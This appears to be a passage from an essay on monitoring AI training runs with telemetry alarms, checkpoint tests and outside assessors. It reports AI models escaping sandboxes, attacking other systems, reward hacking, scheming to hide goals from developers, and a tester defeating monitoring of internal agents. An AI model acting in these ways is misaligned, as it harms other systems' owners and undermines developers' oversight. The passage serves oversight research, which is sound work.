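The reader would also have to know that reasoning was not supposed to be there. Redwood Research suggests a second check that avoids this problem. A program changes only the reasoning in a sample of episodes and scores them again. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the reasoning is reaching the scorer. Redwood Research roughly guesses that noticing the error would have taken one person a few hours, and that building a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of weeks.

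According to Webull, Anthropic aims to bring exposure below 0.1% of episodes. At a rate of 0.1%, a developer would have to read about 3,000 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing one exposed episode. A program that searches every scorer input for passages of the model's reasoning and logs a yes or no for each environment would be better. Because the error was confined to three areas, the affected environments would have stood out in that log even if the overall rate was low.

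A similar log might have caught a bug in the training of Mythos 5. Anthropic had prepared conversations that already contained misbehaviour, to teach the model to report it, but the bug made the model learn from the misbehaviour too. A count of the tokens in that dataset that contribute to the loss would have been too high from the first batch. In tests, the model was about twice as likely as Mythos Preview had been at a comparable point to continue harmful behaviour written into its side of a conversation. Anthropic restarted training from a point before it had introduced the dataset.

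### From an alarm to a decision

Logs like these can find specific errors. For a shift that nobody has anticipated, a developer could use telemetry to decide when to look more closely. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Before the run, the developer writes down the signals, the thresholds and a fixed set of behavioural tests. Staff run the tests several times on one checkpoint to learn how much the scores vary by chance.
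2. When a signal crosses its threshold, a program saves a checkpoint and the most recent training episodes. Training continues, except in environments where the model might reach real systems.
3. The program runs the tests on the saved checkpoint and compares the scores with those of the last checkpoint that passed. The tests include tasks with known flaws in their scoring. Another model reads a sample of the saved episodes.
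4. If the scores differ by more than chance, or if any episode shows serious misconduct, staff carry out a longer assessment. A named person then decides whether to continue, roll back or stop.
5. That person records the decision and the reason for it. Someone else rechecks a random sample of the alarms that staff or the program dismissed.

A developer can reasonably continue the run if staff can trace the change to something harmless, such as a new mix of tasks. Rolling back makes sense once staff know the cause and can remove it, as Anthropic did in February. If the behaviour is serious and nobody can explain it, a rollback may only postpone it, so the developer should stop the run.

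The tests must also stay out of training. Anthropic describes a separation that would suit this purpose. The company holds back its monitoring as a final test, builds a simple separate test to develop a fix, and uses a third set of data for the fix itself.

For the longer assessment, a developer could start from the 24-hour testing window that Anthropic introduced before letting Mythos Preview work as an agent inside the company. Staff ran about a dozen sets of checks in parallel, including replaying a week of real coding requests and trying to get the model to steal its own weights. The tests missed the most concerning behaviours, which appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic gives several reasons, including that very long tasks are hard to simulate and that the worst behaviours were rare. It also concluded that staff should have rehearsed the tests on an earlier version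 of the model.

### What the procedure would cost

At the rates in the earlier 100,000-step example, the alarm would go off about 25 times, and at most one of those alarms would be for a real shift. If each set of quick tests consists of 2,000 episodes and each training step produces 64 episodes, one set takes as much text generation as about 31 training steps. Running a set after every alarm would take as much as about 800 steps, or 0.8% of the run, plus the work of grading the episodes.

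With the error rates assumed earlier for a second check, about two alarms per run would lead to the longer assessment. If each assessment takes 24 hours, that is about two days per run, compared with 25 days if every alarm went straight to the longer assessment.

Storage is manageable. A checkpoint of a trillion-weight model takes 12 terabytes if it stores each weight and Adam's two running averages at four bytes apiece. Twenty-five checkpoints would take 300 terabytes, and the developer could delete most of them once the tests had passed.

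The amount of testing rises quickly if the developer acts on many signals. Tracking 21 statistics could produce about 500 false alarms, and running the quick tests for all of them would take up to 16% of the run's text generation. Tests with fewer episodes would reduce this share but miss more behaviours. Even with 2,000 episodes, a behaviour as rare as Mythos Preview's network workaround, which occurred in 0.05% of episodes, has only a 63% chance of appearing at least once.

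### Is it worth adopting?

Training logs are worth keeping because they take little storage and developers can study them later, once they know what to look for. Most training programs already record the basic numbers, and storing 1,000 statistics at every step of a 100,000-step run would take about 400 megabytes. Anthropic, for example, deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments with exploitable scoring. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while the earlier model, from before this training, did not behave as badly. If Anthropic kept the telemetry from that run, it could check which statistics changed before the behaviour did, although it would need harmless runs for comparison.

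An alarm might also catch episodes that scheduled tests miss. If a behaviour appears for 500 steps and then disappears, tests every 4,000 steps have a 12.5% chance of catching it. A checkpoint saved during those 500 steps would preserve the evidence. An alarm helps only if its signal responds to the behaviour, which nobody has shown for a large model.

Alarm fatigue is a serious objection. In Anthropic's environment reviews, reviewers dismissed correct flags even though each flag pointed to a particular environment they could inspect. An alarm on the weight norm gives reviewers much less information. If only one run in ten contains a shift, staff would carry out about 13 of the longer assessments over ten runs, and on average fewer than one would concern a real shift. After several assessments that found nothing, staff might take the next one less seriously.

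A quiet alarm could also reassure people too much. Suppose a developer thinks a run has a 10% chance of a shift and uses an alarm that misses 83% of shifts, like Nghiem and colleagues' fine-tuning monitor, but never gives a false alarm. If the alarm stays quiet, the chance of a shift only drops to about 8%.

A developer choosing between paying for a new alarm and paying for longer, more realistic tests should probably choose the tests. In Karlov and Kravatskiy's comparison, evenly spaced tests beat triggered ones once the developer could run 12 of them. Anthropic says that reliably finding the most concerning behaviours before release remains difficult, and the 24-hour window suggests that longer, more realistic tests would help.

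Running the alarm silently at first would avoid much of this conflict. For several runs, the program would record when the alarm would have gone off and save a checkpoint each time, but nobody would have to respond. Staff could later test those checkpoints alongside others chosen at random. If the alarm's checkpoints showed no more behavioural changes than the random ones, the developer could drop the alarm before anyone came to rely on it.

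### Outside assessors and what they would need to see

Two proposals would let outsiders examine a training run. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) is mainly about scheming, in which a model pursues misaligned goals and hides this from its developers. A finished model could pass every test if it chose carefully when to misbehave and nobody could follow its reasoning well enough to catch it. An earlier checkpoint might choose less carefully, or its reasoning might be easier to follow. Apollo Research is very uncertain whether scheming would be easier to detect during training, but considers it likely enough to justify checking.

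The proposal would give outsiders three levels of access. They could test intermediate checkpoints, directly or by sending tests for the developer to run. They could inspect training data, environments and the model's training episodes. They could also review the developer's decisions, using a record of what staff observed at each intervention and how they responded. Apollo Research worries that a developer who adjusts training whenever reasoning looks bad may end up teaching the model to produce better-looking reasoning. Each adjustment could be sensible on its own, so reviewers would need the full record to see the pattern.

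Secrecy is the main obstacle. Training data is valuable mostly in bulk, so the developer can keep it on its own computers and limit how much leaves. The training method is harder to protect, because even a few sentences describing it may be valuable and an assessor will remember them. Apollo Research therefore suggests starting with old runs, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. Assessments could run alongside training, so they need not delay a release.

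Apollo Research lists reward signals and training episode metadata among the things to examine, but not weight or gradient logs. Assessors can test checkpoints without these logs, but the logs could help them choose which checkpoints to test and which stretch of data to request. The logs could also expose secrets, since a curve may reveal the learning rate schedule. To avoid this, the developer could run the assessors' alarm program itself and return only the steps that triggered an alarm. To review decisions, assessors would need a record of every alarm, including those that staff dismissed, and the date of any change to a threshold.

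Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside the company. They recommend continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a way to take serious concerns to the board. Evaluators would have the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work, which could include access to monitoring systems and training environments.

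AI developers hosted outside evaluators in two short pilots in 2026. In March, one person from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators.

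An embedded evaluator could check whether an alarm system works as the company describes. The evaluator would need permission to run tests on saved checkpoints and read access to the live and archived telemetry, the alarm rules and the record of decisions. At OpenAI, the evaluators could not query the model involved in the incident or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. An evaluator who had the telemetry but not the checkpoints could see that something had changed at a certain step but could not find out what the model had started to do.
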